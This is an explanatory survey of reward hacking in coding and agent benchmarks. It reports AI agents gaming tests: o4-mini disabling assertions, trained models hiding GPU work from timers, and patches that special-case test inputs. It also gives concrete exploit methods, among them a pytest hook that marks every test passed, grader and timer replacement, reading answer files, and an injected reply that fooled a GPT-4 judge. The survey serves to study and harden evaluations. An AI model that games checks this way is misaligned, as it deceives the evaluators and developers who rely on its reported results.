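# Single shortcuts that pass many tests in coding and agent evaluations

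## What does it mean for one shortcut to pass many tests?

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, run commands and edit code, trying again over many steps. AI companies, their customers and government institutes compare these agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. The marking program, or grader, checks something a computer can check easily, usually whether a set of tests passes, but the people who built the benchmark want to know whether the agent did the work. A shortcut is any way of passing a task without doing what its instructions ask. Researchers usually call gaining score or reward this way "reward hacking".

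The tasks in a benchmark tend to share most of their grading code, so a single shortcut that works against the shared code may work on all of them and add dozens or hundreds of passes. A shortcut that works on only one task barely changes the score of a benchmark with several hundred tasks.

### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench is a useful example of how these evaluations work because its code is public. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Each task comes from a contribution in which a developer fixed a reported problem and changed the project's tests. The agent gets the text of the problem report and the code from before the fix. The graders keep the developer's fix, called the reference solution or gold patch, hidden from the agent.

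The original set has 2,294 tasks. Many later scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, 500 of those tasks that OpenAI selected with software engineers in 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

One of the 500 concerns usernames in Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break, because a symbol in a search pattern, meant to match the end of the name, also matched just before a final line break. The pattern appeared in two places, and the developers put a stricter symbol in both, so the reference solution changes two lines.

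An agent given this task looks around the project, edits it and produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The patch then goes to the harness, the shared code that sets up tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and records results. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this evaluation harness from an "agent harness", the software that connects a model to its tools.) SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists five steps for grading a patch: prepare a container, apply the patch, run the tests, grade, and report. A container is a closed-off software environment with its own files, which lets the same test run give the same result on different machines. SWE-bench builds its containers in layers. Tasks share the bottom layer, which holds the language tools, and tasks from one project can share a layer with that project's libraries, so only the top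 layer is specific to a single task.

Two groups of tests decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username with a trailing line break and check that it is rejected. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, to catch patches that fix one bug but break something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. The agent sees neither group, and if it edits the project's existing test files, the harness restores them before grading.

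The test program prints its results as text, typically one line per test with a name and a verdict. The harness saves the text, and a separate program, the log parser, turns it into a list of test names marked as passed, failed or skipped. The grading code looks up the required tests in that list. As the code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* shows, a task normally counts as "resolved" only if every fail-to-pass test has passed and no pass-to-pass test has failed. The benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved, so a patch that fails one required test gets no partial credit.

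The grader scores a patch only from text that a test program printed inside a container where the agent's own code was also running. It works the same way for every task, and a single log parser serves all the Django tasks, which make up nearly half of SWE-bench Verified according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* explains that the harness then leaves a folder for each task with the patch, the test output and a short report, plus a summary that counts the resolved tasks. Earned and unearned passes look identical in that summary, so someone has to open the patch or the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did and wrote during its attempt, to tell them apart.

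### Shared flaws, repeated methods and faulty tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a gap between what the evaluator wants the agent to do, "update the code to fix the specified issue", and what the grading function only requires it to do, "cause the code to pass the unit tests". CAISI's *Background* to the same work argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, since a pass that bypassed the task is uninformative whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

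An agent can use this gap to pass many tests if there is a shared flaw, meaning a weakness in grading code or in an environment that many tasks use. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in SWE-bench, where a patch could add a small file that changed the results the test program reported. (SWE-bench has since added a check against this.) The file has nothing to do with usernames or any other bug, so an agent could reuse it unchanged from one task to the next.

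Wang and colleagues also built a coding agent that audits benchmarks automatically, and ran it on ten agent benchmarks. It reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either exactly one task or every task in the benchmark. The total depends on how the agent divided up its findings, so I would not rely on the exact count.

The split itself is easier to believe, because a flaw is usually in either a task's own files or the code that all tasks share.

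An agent can repeat the same kind of shortcut across tasks that need not share a flaw. CAISI found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but clearly would not work as repairs. In one task, the bug report concerned an assertion, a line that stops the program when some condition does not hold, which failed on certain inputs. The agent disabled the assertion and left the underlying problem alone. Elsewhere it added special handling for the cases in the tests. The agent has to find the right line to disable or the right case to handle in each task, and no single change to the harness would stop it, so someone would have to strengthen the tests task by task.

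The best way to tell a single shortcut from a repeated method is to check whether one repair would remove all the passes. If it would, the passes have the same mechanism, however different they look in the trajectories. For example, an agent that looks up the real fix online has to search again for every task, which resembles a repeated method. But cutting off internet access would end all the searches at once, so the mechanism is a shared flaw in the environment.

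Some faulty tests are isolated, meaning they check too little on one task and don't affect any other. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Its agent-assisted review flagged tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 4.1% of tasks, and its human reviewers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4%. An agent can benefit from such a test without any trick if it leaves part of the job undone and no test covers that part. These faults can add up to a fair number of passes, but finding one doesn't help an agent with the next.

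Faulty tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct work. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as showing that incorrect solutions can pass, which is the reverse of its main finding.

### Reach, use and inflation

People discussing shortcuts often don't distinguish between how many tasks a flaw could let an agent pass, how often agents use it, and how much of a published score came from it.

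Reach is the number or share of a benchmark's tasks that a flaw or shortcut can pass. It is a property of the benchmark, and an auditor can measure it by trying the shortcut on every task. A task is hackable if a known shortcut passes it. On nine of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, their tool's exploits passed nearly all the tasks without solving any. This result shows a serious weakness in the benchmarks, but the tool was instructed to look for exploits, so the result does not show whether any ordinary agent has ever used them.

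A shortcut's use, meaning how often agents take it in ordinary runs, varies with the model, its instructions and its tools. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's past logs for passes that came from cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that the agent had looked up newer code in 0.1% of logs and disabled checks in 0.2%. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known security holes, they found cheating in 4.8% of logs. All of these figures are lower bounds, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks, but the figures are hard to compare because the tasks and counting methods differ.

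Attempted shortcuts also need to be distinguished from successful ones. CAISI saw several models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified, including o4-mini, which did so eight times. The harness restored the files, so none of the edits produced a pass. Conversely, a flaw that agents could exploit on all 500 tasks adds nothing to the score of an agent that never uses it.

Inflation is the part of a published score that came from shortcuts. It is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it depends on what the agent would have scored with the shortcut closed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro retrieved the known fix rather than deriving it. Subtracting those runs from the score could understate the model's ability, because the agent might have solved some of the tasks without copying. When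 Jain's team reran the evaluation with the project history sealed and internet access restricted, scores dropped sharply. That drop is a better estimate of inflation than the 63%, although the restrictions could also have removed some legitimate help.

### Seventy passes out of a hundred

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent passes 70 of them, so its raw score is 70%. A reviewer then reads every trajectory and sorts the passes by cause.

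| Cause of the pass | Passes |
|---|---|
| Earned: the agent did what the task asked | 40 |
| A shared flaw in how the harness collects test results | 24 |
| A second mechanism: answers left in a folder that a few tasks share | 4 |
| A third mechanism: a comparison routine that accepts any output | 2 |

The flaw in the collection of test results could have passed all 100 tasks. The agent happened to use it on 24.

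An average over tasks gives every pass the same weight, which assumes that each task is a separate test of the agent's ability. That is reasonable enough for the 40 earned passes, since repairing a username check and repairing a fault in a plotting library are different pieces of work. For the 24 passes from the shared flaw, the agent found one weakness and reused it across tasks. The later passes added almost no information about the agent, and even the first was no evidence that it could repair software.

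The number of passes gained through the shortcut also depends more on the benchmark than on the agent. If the builders had used the same harness for twice as many tasks, the same discovery could have produced many more passes with no improvement in the agent. If they fix the flaw, all 24 passes lose their support at once. The usual formulas for error bars add to the problem because they treat each task as an independent draw, which makes the 70% look more certain than it is.

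Counting the unearned passes one by one can also mislead. The agent got thirty passes through shortcuts, but someone repairing the benchmark has three things to fix.

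## How can one flaw in a shared grader pass every task?

A shared grader repeats the same few steps on every task. It may collect test results, time a program, look up an answer or read a reply. An agent that can interfere with one of these steps can pass a task without understanding it, and the same method will probably work on the next one. Security engineers speak of a trust boundary, the line between what only the evaluator controls and what the agent could have changed. In most of the cases below, the grader uses something from the agent's side of that line as if it came from the evaluator's.

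### A test report the agent can rewrite

Before running the tests, SWE-bench's harness restores the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, but it leaves any new files that the agent added.

Many Python projects run their tests with pytest. When pytest finds a file named conftest.py in the project folder, it loads the file before running any tests. Programmers use this file to prepare test data, for example, and to define hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed moments, such as just after a test finishes. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line conftest.py whose hook changes the outcome of every test to "passed".

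Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a plotting library, and the agent's patch only adds this file. The harness applies the patch, restores the developers' test files and starts pytest, which loads the agent's file. The fail-to-pass tests fail because the bug is still there, but the hook changes each failure to a pass before pytest prints the result. The log parser copies these passes into its list, and the grading code finds every required test there and marks the task as resolved. The parser and the grading code worked correctly, but nothing in the text they received showed that the passes were false.

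Wang and colleagues report that the same file passed all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, although elsewhere in the paper they write that it passed "almost all" of the tasks in SWE-bench. The weaker claim fits better with how the benchmark works, because the Django tasks normally run under Django's own test program, which does not load pytest's files. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the exploit reached those tasks. It could have used another gap in the harness, which accepted any printed line in the right format, regardless of which program had printed it.

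SWE-bench Pro covers several programming languages, so the exploit needed several forms. For Python tasks, the patch added a configuration file that overwrote the log parser, which sat in the same container. For Go tasks, a new test package overwrote it. The replacement parser searched the project for anything that looked like a test name and listed it as passed. Extra names did not matter, because the grader only checked that the required tests were on the list. For JavaScript tasks, the patch only had to print results in the format that the original parser accepted. The team passed all 731 tasks with these exploits. Judging by which repairs would remove the passes, there are probably two mechanisms here, because moving the parser out of the container would stop the overwriting but not the false printed results.

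FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long coding tasks, has an even more direct weakness. Its grading script runs after the agent in the same environment and writes the score to a file, which the harness then reads. One exploit got full marks on all 17 tasks by writing a perfect score to that file in advance. Because the grading script would normally overwrite that score, the exploit also replaced the Python interpreter with a program that detects the grading script and writes the perfect score again.

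### Clocks and system programs the agent can replace

KernelBench asks a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that do calculations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Each kernel has to produce the same numbers as a reference program and run faster. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes 5 milliseconds where the reference takes 10 has a speedup of 2. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader for the 100 first-level tasks has no task-specific logic. It compiles the kernel, checks the shape and values of its output, and times it.

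The grader times each kernel with a standard Python function. The submitted code runs in the same Python process as the grader, so it can replace that function with one that always returns zero. The kernel's measured runtime is then zero, and its speedup comes out as infinite. Every task uses the same harness, so the replacement works on all of them.

An agent can also inflate its speedup by slowing down the reference program it is compared with. On a task about averaging blocks of numbers, one of Zhong and colleagues' attacking agents searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run, which raised the reported speedup to 93,862. That agent could read the grader's code. Agents that could not read it made 49 attempts at the same task, and none came up with this attack, so the number of tasks a flaw affects is a poor guide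 to how easily an agent will find it.

A kernel can avoid being timed without altering the timer. Graphics processors take work from queues called streams, and KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. A kernel that puts its work on a second stream returns almost at once, so the timer records little more than the time needed to start the job. The work finishes before the grader checks the output, so the results are correct.

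There is good evidence that models learn this without being asked to. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model by reinforcement learning that gave faster kernels more reward. In the first version of the training, 82 of 250 kernels used the second stream to look faster than they were, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. On a later benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents replaced timing functions in 134 submissions, or 3.3% of the total, and hid work on other streams in another 100. Automatic checks caught these and other exploits and rejected 14.5% of all submissions. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was doing the calculation at lower precision than the task required, which did not involve tampering with the timing.

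The weakness comes from where the timer runs. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the timer in a separate client program, which sends a request to the system running the kernel and measures the time until the answer arrives. Work on a second stream still delays the answer, so the measured time includes it.

On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, the grader depends on many programs, not just a clock. After the agent finishes, the harness copies the tests into the container where the agent worked, usually with administrator rights. The test script then uses a standard download program to fetch an installer for the software that runs the tests.

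Wang and colleagues' exploit replaces the download program. When the test script tries to download the installer, the replacement supplies a fake one, which installs a fake test runner. The fake runner prints passing results and records full marks. The agent needs to know only that the script will begin with that download, not what the tests check.

Replacing a system program does not always help with so many tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One agent replaced the program that reports the display's settings with a script that printed the three resolutions. The script passes this task but would be useless on almost any other, because the program it replaced was part of one task's test, whereas the download program was part of the routine that all the tasks shared.

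### Answers within the agent's reach

WebArena gives an agent a web browser and 812 tasks on copies of ordinary websites, such as finding a shop's best-selling product. Each task has a settings file that contains the instructions and the correct answer, and these files sit on the same machine as the browser. The browser can open local files, so in Wang and colleagues' exploit, the agent opens the current task's settings file, reads the answer and submits it. The files are numbered by task, so the agent can do the same on the next task.

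The team reports that this passed all 812 tasks, but for some of them the grader uses a language model to check whether the agent's answer matches the reference. In the team's run, one script replaced both this judge and the model behind the agent, and it always returned a verdict in the agent's favor. An ordinary agent would not control the judge. These tasks would probably have passed with a real judge too, since the agent's answer was a copy of the reference, but the run did not test that.

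An agent can sometimes get the answers even when the answer file is hidden. MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and it keeps the answers in a folder that the agent has no permission to read. But its builders made each hidden test set by splitting public contest data at random with a fixed seed, the starting number for a random-number generator. Anyone who runs the same split with the same seed gets the same test set and its answers. The agent could download the data from the internet, and it had a copy of the script that split it. It passed 74 of the 75 contests without opening the hidden folder.

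Answers can also turn up in the computer's memory. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained to write GPU kernels, reports that KernelBench ran the reference program just before the submitted kernel and let the kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that calculated only part of its result could still pass, because the memory already held the correct numbers for the rest. The developers fixed this by running the submitted kernel first. Coding benchmarks can have the same sort of leak when agents find answers in a project's version history.

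### Replies that pass whatever they contain

A few graders barely check the agent's work. FieldWorkArena tests agents on tasks from real workplaces, and Wang and colleagues cite its validator as an example of a gap in scoring logic. The validator awards full marks if the last message in the conversation came from the assistant. It doesn't check the message's content, so any reply passes.

Terminal-Bench had a subtler version of the problem. It counted a task as solved if every test in the results had passed. If the parser found no test results, the task still counted as solved, because a check that every item in a list has passed returns true when the list is empty.

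Loose text matching can have a similar effect. WebArena accepted many replies that contained the correct answer, with no penalty for the rest of the text. An agent could answer every question with a list of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 followed by "yes" and "no". After the team had blocked the other shortcuts, a fixed answer of this kind still passed 52 of the 812 tasks.

When the grader is a language model, a fixed reply has to mislead the grader about what it is reading. The best-known demonstration is *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction, on AlpacaEval 2.0. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, a version of GPT-4 compared the null model's reply with a reference model's reply and chose the one it judged better.

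The successful reply imitated the format the benchmark used to present questions to the judge. It told the judge to ignore the outputs above, then supplied a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty replies. A judge that mistook the fake section for the real one had two equally good replies to choose between. GPT-4 tended to choose the first in such cases, and the team had arranged the labels so that this choice favored the null model. They also designed the text to work when the benchmark reversed the order of the replies. Replies that instead claimed to be accurate and complete, or told the judge to choose them, won less than 1% of comparisons.

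The handwritten version had a win rate of 76.8% on the benchmark's main measure. The team then ran an automated search for a string of characters to put in front of it, which raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified entry from a real model scored 57.5%. The search used public instructions from a different dataset, so the reply did not depend on any question in AlpacaEval. The main measure corrects for length to stop models from winning with long answers, and this correction raised the score of the short cheating reply. Without the correction, the version with the added string had a win rate of 76.9%. The same approach matched or beat the best verified scores on two other benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge.

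I would not assume that current judges are as easy to fool, since the experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4. The attack also needed a determined person with repeated access to the judge. An agent benchmark can still have the underlying weakness. WebArena inserted the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without separating the two, so an agent could put instructions to the judge in its answer. Wang and colleagues rate this type of flaw among the less severe they found.

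### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

The audit behind many of these examples grew out of earlier work at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers ran an automated scanner on 13 benchmarks and reported 45 working exploits. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) described a follow-up on eight benchmarks. The exploits scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using desktop software). A month later, Wang and colleagues reported exploits for all 369 OSWorld tasks. The figures from such audits depend on how hard the auditors try, so a low one may only mean that they stopped early.

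The BenchJack tool directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark works and where a tested agent's output enters the grader. It then searches for flaws and records which tasks each one affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it until the exploit passes as many tasks as possible. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent setup, and may not alter the benchmark beforehand. It may use only information and actions available to a model during a real run.

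BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw:

- the agent and the grader share an environment (isolation failure);
- the agent can reach the answers;
- the grader runs the agent's text as code;
- the agent's text can give instructions to a language-model judge;
- the grader matches text too loosely;
- the scoring logic skips a necessary check;
- the grader relies on output that the agent could have changed (untrusted output);
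- the agent has permissions it does not need.

Wang and colleagues name one or two major flaws for each benchmark, the ones that made the exploit possible.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Major flaw | Tasks passed by the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Untrusted output | 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Isolation failure; untrusted output | 731 |
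| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Isolation failure; untrusted output | 17 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 75 | Answers within reach; scoring logic | 74 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Isolation failure | 79 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Isolation failure | All (reported as 241 of 241) |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 369 | Untrusted output | 369 |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 | Answers within reach; loose matching | 812 |
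| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,030 | Runs the agent's text as code | 5,000 |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Runs the agent's text as code | 300 |

The paper gives two different totals for Terminal-Bench, perhaps because the exploit ran on a different version of the benchmark. The score on SkillsBench was just under 90%, which is near-perfect only by a generous standard. The nine missed tasks failed because of a problem with the container software, so they were not necessarily harder to exploit.

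In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader ran some answers as Python code. The exploit's answer was a short program that replaced the grader's comparison routine with one that always reported a match. The replacement stayed in place, so every later database task passed whatever the agent answered. On SWE-bench, by contrast, each task starts in a fresh container, so the agent has to submit its file again for each one.

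AgentBench was also the only benchmark on which the exploit clearly fell short of a near-perfect score. Its 300 database tasks share a grader that the other 603 tasks do not use, and the exploit scored zero on those 603. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so this flaw is an exception.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how exposed it is. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, 50 flaws that each affect a different task could add at most 10 percentage points to a score, and only if an agent exploited all 50. A single isolation failure could raise the score to 100%.

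Wang and colleagues found far fewer isolation failures than gaps in scoring logic or places where graders ran the agent's text. An agent would have to exploit most of the other flaws case by case, but isolation failures tended to work on every task at once. Builders usually decide once where the grader will run and which files it will read, and that decision applies to every task. Isolation failures or untrusted output appear as major flaws in six of the ten benchmarks in the table. In the team's patching experiments, benchmarks where the agent and grader shared an environment were also among the hardest to repair.

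The boundaries between the classes are less reliable than this broad pattern. Wang and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified under untrusted output in their table, but elsewhere they use the exploit for that benchmark as their main example of an isolation failure. Both descriptions fit, since the agent could alter the test report only because its code ran alongside the tests.

### Were these exploits too artificial to matter?

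The audit shows that someone can get a near-perfect score on most of these benchmarks without solving any tasks, but not that anyone has published a score obtained this way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that models might find some of the exploits hard to construct.

Anon84 (2026) shared the group's April report on Hacker News as *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, and a commenter called mzelling replied that it only showed "how benchmarks could in theory be gamed". The commenter argued that an agent that controls the computer where its scores are recorded can obviously falsify them, and that the more interesting question is whether agents do so without researchers setting them up for it.

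Another commenter, tedsanders, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the company blocks certain searches, closes loopholes and reads model outputs to catch unexpected exploits. According to the comment, OpenAI could skip this work, report higher scores and still comply with the public version of the benchmark. An employee's forum comment is weak evidence about how well these checks work, but it shows why a flaw in a public grader need not affect every score a company reports.

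The team built the exploits on purpose. They are simple enough that an agent could write them too, since a model that can repair a plotting library can also write a nine-line configuration file. The audit doesn't establish whether an agent would discover the flaw during a normal run and choose to use it.

Zhong and colleagues came closer to those conditions by hiding the graders' code. They gave three leading models only the task descriptions and working environments for 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to look for shortcuts. The models found shortcuts on 323 tasks (16%). A later paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), reports the same number of successful exploit trajectories but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%).

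In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, models passed 13 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks through shortcuts, whereas BenchJack's exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task in its run. Much of the difference is probably because BenchJack could read the test scripts and see that they all began with the same download, while the models could not. Even the models' lower rate is little evidence of how often they would cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers had told them to cheat.

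Evidence about ordinary use has to come from agents that nobody asked to find an exploit. The GPU kernels that hid work from the timer are one example. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks and found that confirmed exploits clustered around a few weaknesses. It singles out access to reference solutions through project history, which lets an agent copy an answer. Most of the exploits in BenchJack's audit instead falsified the results.

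## How can one method pass many tasks when each has its own tests?

An agent can reuse a shortcut across tasks without exploiting a flaw in shared grading code. It can delete the code that makes a test fail, or write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. Both methods work in any project whose tests are weak enough, although the agent has to redo the work for each task.

### Repairs that only delete code

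Researchers ran into this problem years before language models could repair software. Around 2010, several teams built programs that made many small changes to faulty source code and kept any version that passed the project's tests. In 2012, the developers of GenProg, one of the best known of these programs, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind this result and found that only 110 gave the right output on GenProg's own tests. The other 304 had passed because of grading flaws in two projects, the programming language PHP and the image library libtiff. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it with the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash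 the script, and the harness counted some crashes as successes. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that a program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right.

Of the 110 patches that really passed, Qi and colleagues judged only 5 correct, and those fixed 2 of the 105 defects. 104 of the 110 amounted to a single deletion, either removing a line or block of code or making a function or program stop early.

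Deletion works when one test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses. In libtiff, for instance, a safety check on large numbers sometimes raised false alarms. One test exposed this, but no test required the check to catch a real problem. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code remotely. The patches for a defect in gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

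The team then built Kali, a repair program that could only remove functionality. It could delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early, so it had fewer than 1,700 possible changes to try for each defect. The researchers repaired the grading flaws before they ran Kali, and it still found patches that passed every test for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. It found a correct patch for three of the 27, and its patches for the other 24 were wrong. Deleting code is sometimes the right repair, and for two of the three correctly patched defects, the developers' own fix also just deleted an "if" statement.

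Kali passed about a quarter of the tasks with one kind of edit, even though each task had its own tests. It could not read bug reports, and it did not exploit the harness. Better tests did not make the repair program GenProg produce correct patches either. When the team added tests that exposed its wrong patches and ran it again, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After the team added two more tests, it produced no patches.

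### Code that recognizes the test

A language model can delete code too, as o4-mini did when it disabled a failing assertion. It can also special-case the tests, which means reading them, or guessing what they contain, and writing code to suit them. The code checks for something that identifies the test, such as an input, a file name or a random seed, and returns the expected result, but the bug remains whenever the code is used outside the tests.

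Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, collected such patches by prompting Anthropic's Claude models to attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from Django or Astropy, an astronomy library. The attacking model received the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It then proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. An agent in an ordinary SWE-bench run receives only the bug report and the code.

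In one Django task, web responses receive their content as a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to raw binary data. The reference solution sends the data the object holds. One of the attacker's patches always sends the word "memoryview", because that is the sample data in the test. The patch passes, but a website using it to send a photo would send that word instead.

Other patches from the same audit recognize other features of the tests:

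| What the patch looks for or assumes | What the patch does | What a real fix does |
|---|---|---|
| A property named "bar" | Fills in the missing documentation for that property only | Handles every such property |
| A certificate file named client.crt | Sets the security options to the values in the test | Uses the options the user chose |
| A database named "other" | Always saves to that database | Saves to the database in use |
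| The name of one test module | Lets that module run its database updates | Lets every package of the same kind do so |
| Either of two test functions on the call stack | Corrects the behavior only while one of them is running | Corrects it for every caller |

The call stack in the last row is the list of functions running at a given moment, which a Python program can inspect. The patch used it to check whether a test had called the code.

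The patch that looks for "bar" is useless on the database task, but a model that can write that patch can probably write one for the database task too. Most of these patches would fail a test with a different input, but each task would need its own new test.

### Wrong fixes in released training data

Rajan had told the attacking models to cheat, but also checked patches from more ordinary runs. The SWE-smith project had released 5,016 trajectories used to train a coding model, each kept because the agent's patch passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference solutions, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the bug report.

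A language model reviewed the 169 patches that gave different results, since a different result is not always wrong. It judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. Many of the others differed harmlessly, for example in the order of their results. A second model counted more wrong fixes. The rate is 6.4% if both models must call a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labeled any of these cases, and the sample came from only 12 of the 123 projects in the data. Rajan did not choose those 12 at random. A further pass over the trajectories brought the number of wrong fixes to 324.

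At least two of the original 60 clearly special-cased the tests. One patch skipped the exact path through a data structure that the test checked. The other exploited a fixed random seed, which gives a test the same "random" numbers on every run. The agent's code checked whether the random-number generator had started from one of the test's seeds and, if so, returned an answer from a table the agent had written in advance.

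Other patches look more like careless or unfinished work. One made a program load only 400 of its 589 lexers, which split source code into its parts. Another removed security checks from a login service, much as GenProg had removed the check in libtiff. These patches also passed the tests, whether or not the agent had been looking for a shortcut.

Rajan found lower rates in two other public training sets, 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. The second figure is nine wrong fixes out of 384. Seven were incomplete or broke something else. In the other two, the developers had combined the bug fix with unrelated work and the tests covered only the unrelated work, so a patch could pass without fixing the bug. These percentages therefore include all wrong fixes that passed the tests, only some of which were special-casing.

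### Three fake displays

The shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues collected show that command-line tasks, like bug-fix tasks, can have weak tests. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier release of the same collection. The team ran more than 40,000 attempts and picked out 395 tasks with at least one apparent exploit, then attacked those tasks again with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

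The April release has 331 hackable tasks, but the June paper by Zhong and colleagues reports 323. The later count has three fewer tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, and five fewer from Terminal-Bench and related collections. Neither paper explains the change. If a later check removed the eight tasks, the number of successful exploits should have fallen too, but both papers report 3,632. The five source collections also overlap, so only 1,860 of the 1,968 audited tasks are distinct. The hackable share is between 16% and 18%, depending on the counts used.

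Bercovich and colleagues emphasize that the exploits target individual tasks and not the harness, which makes them harder to patch. But the same methods kept recurring. In 2,243 of the exploits, the agent wrote something that passed the tests but did none of the real work. In 1,071 it made up the expected output, and in 428 it replaced or altered a system program or library. Some exploits used more than one of these methods.

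Zhong and colleagues give an example of special-casing by an agent that could not read the grader. The agent had to write a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports on their health. The test files had names that included "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", so the agent's script ignored the data and used the file names. On another task, the agent had to make a service wait for its data disk before starting. It added the required setting as a comment, which the computer ignores, but the test passed because it only searched for the setting's text.

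One task can have several weaknesses of this kind. For example, in the virtual-display task, number 1219 in SETA, the agent has to install and configure a display driver so that the standard program xrandr lists three screen resolutions.

The agents found three ways to pass without setting up a display:

- They built empty software packages with the same names as the required driver and tools. The package manager then listed them as installed.
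- They started a process that did nothing but had the display server's name and settings in the list of running programs. They also wrote files that made the startup script appear to have succeeded.
- They replaced xrandr with a script that printed the three resolutions.

Checking that xrandr is genuine would stop only the last of these. Each exploit needs its own fix, so this one task has three mechanisms, whereas the download flaw in Terminal-Bench was a single mechanism that affected the whole benchmark. The same ideas can still work on other tasks. Empty packages, for example, should pass any task whose tests only check the package manager's list of installed packages.

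### What a hackability rate measures

The share of tasks that an audit finds hackable depends heavily on which model attacks them. Rajan tried two models on the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and ran the stronger one three times, both with and without the excerpt from the reference solution.

| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
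| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8% on average) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

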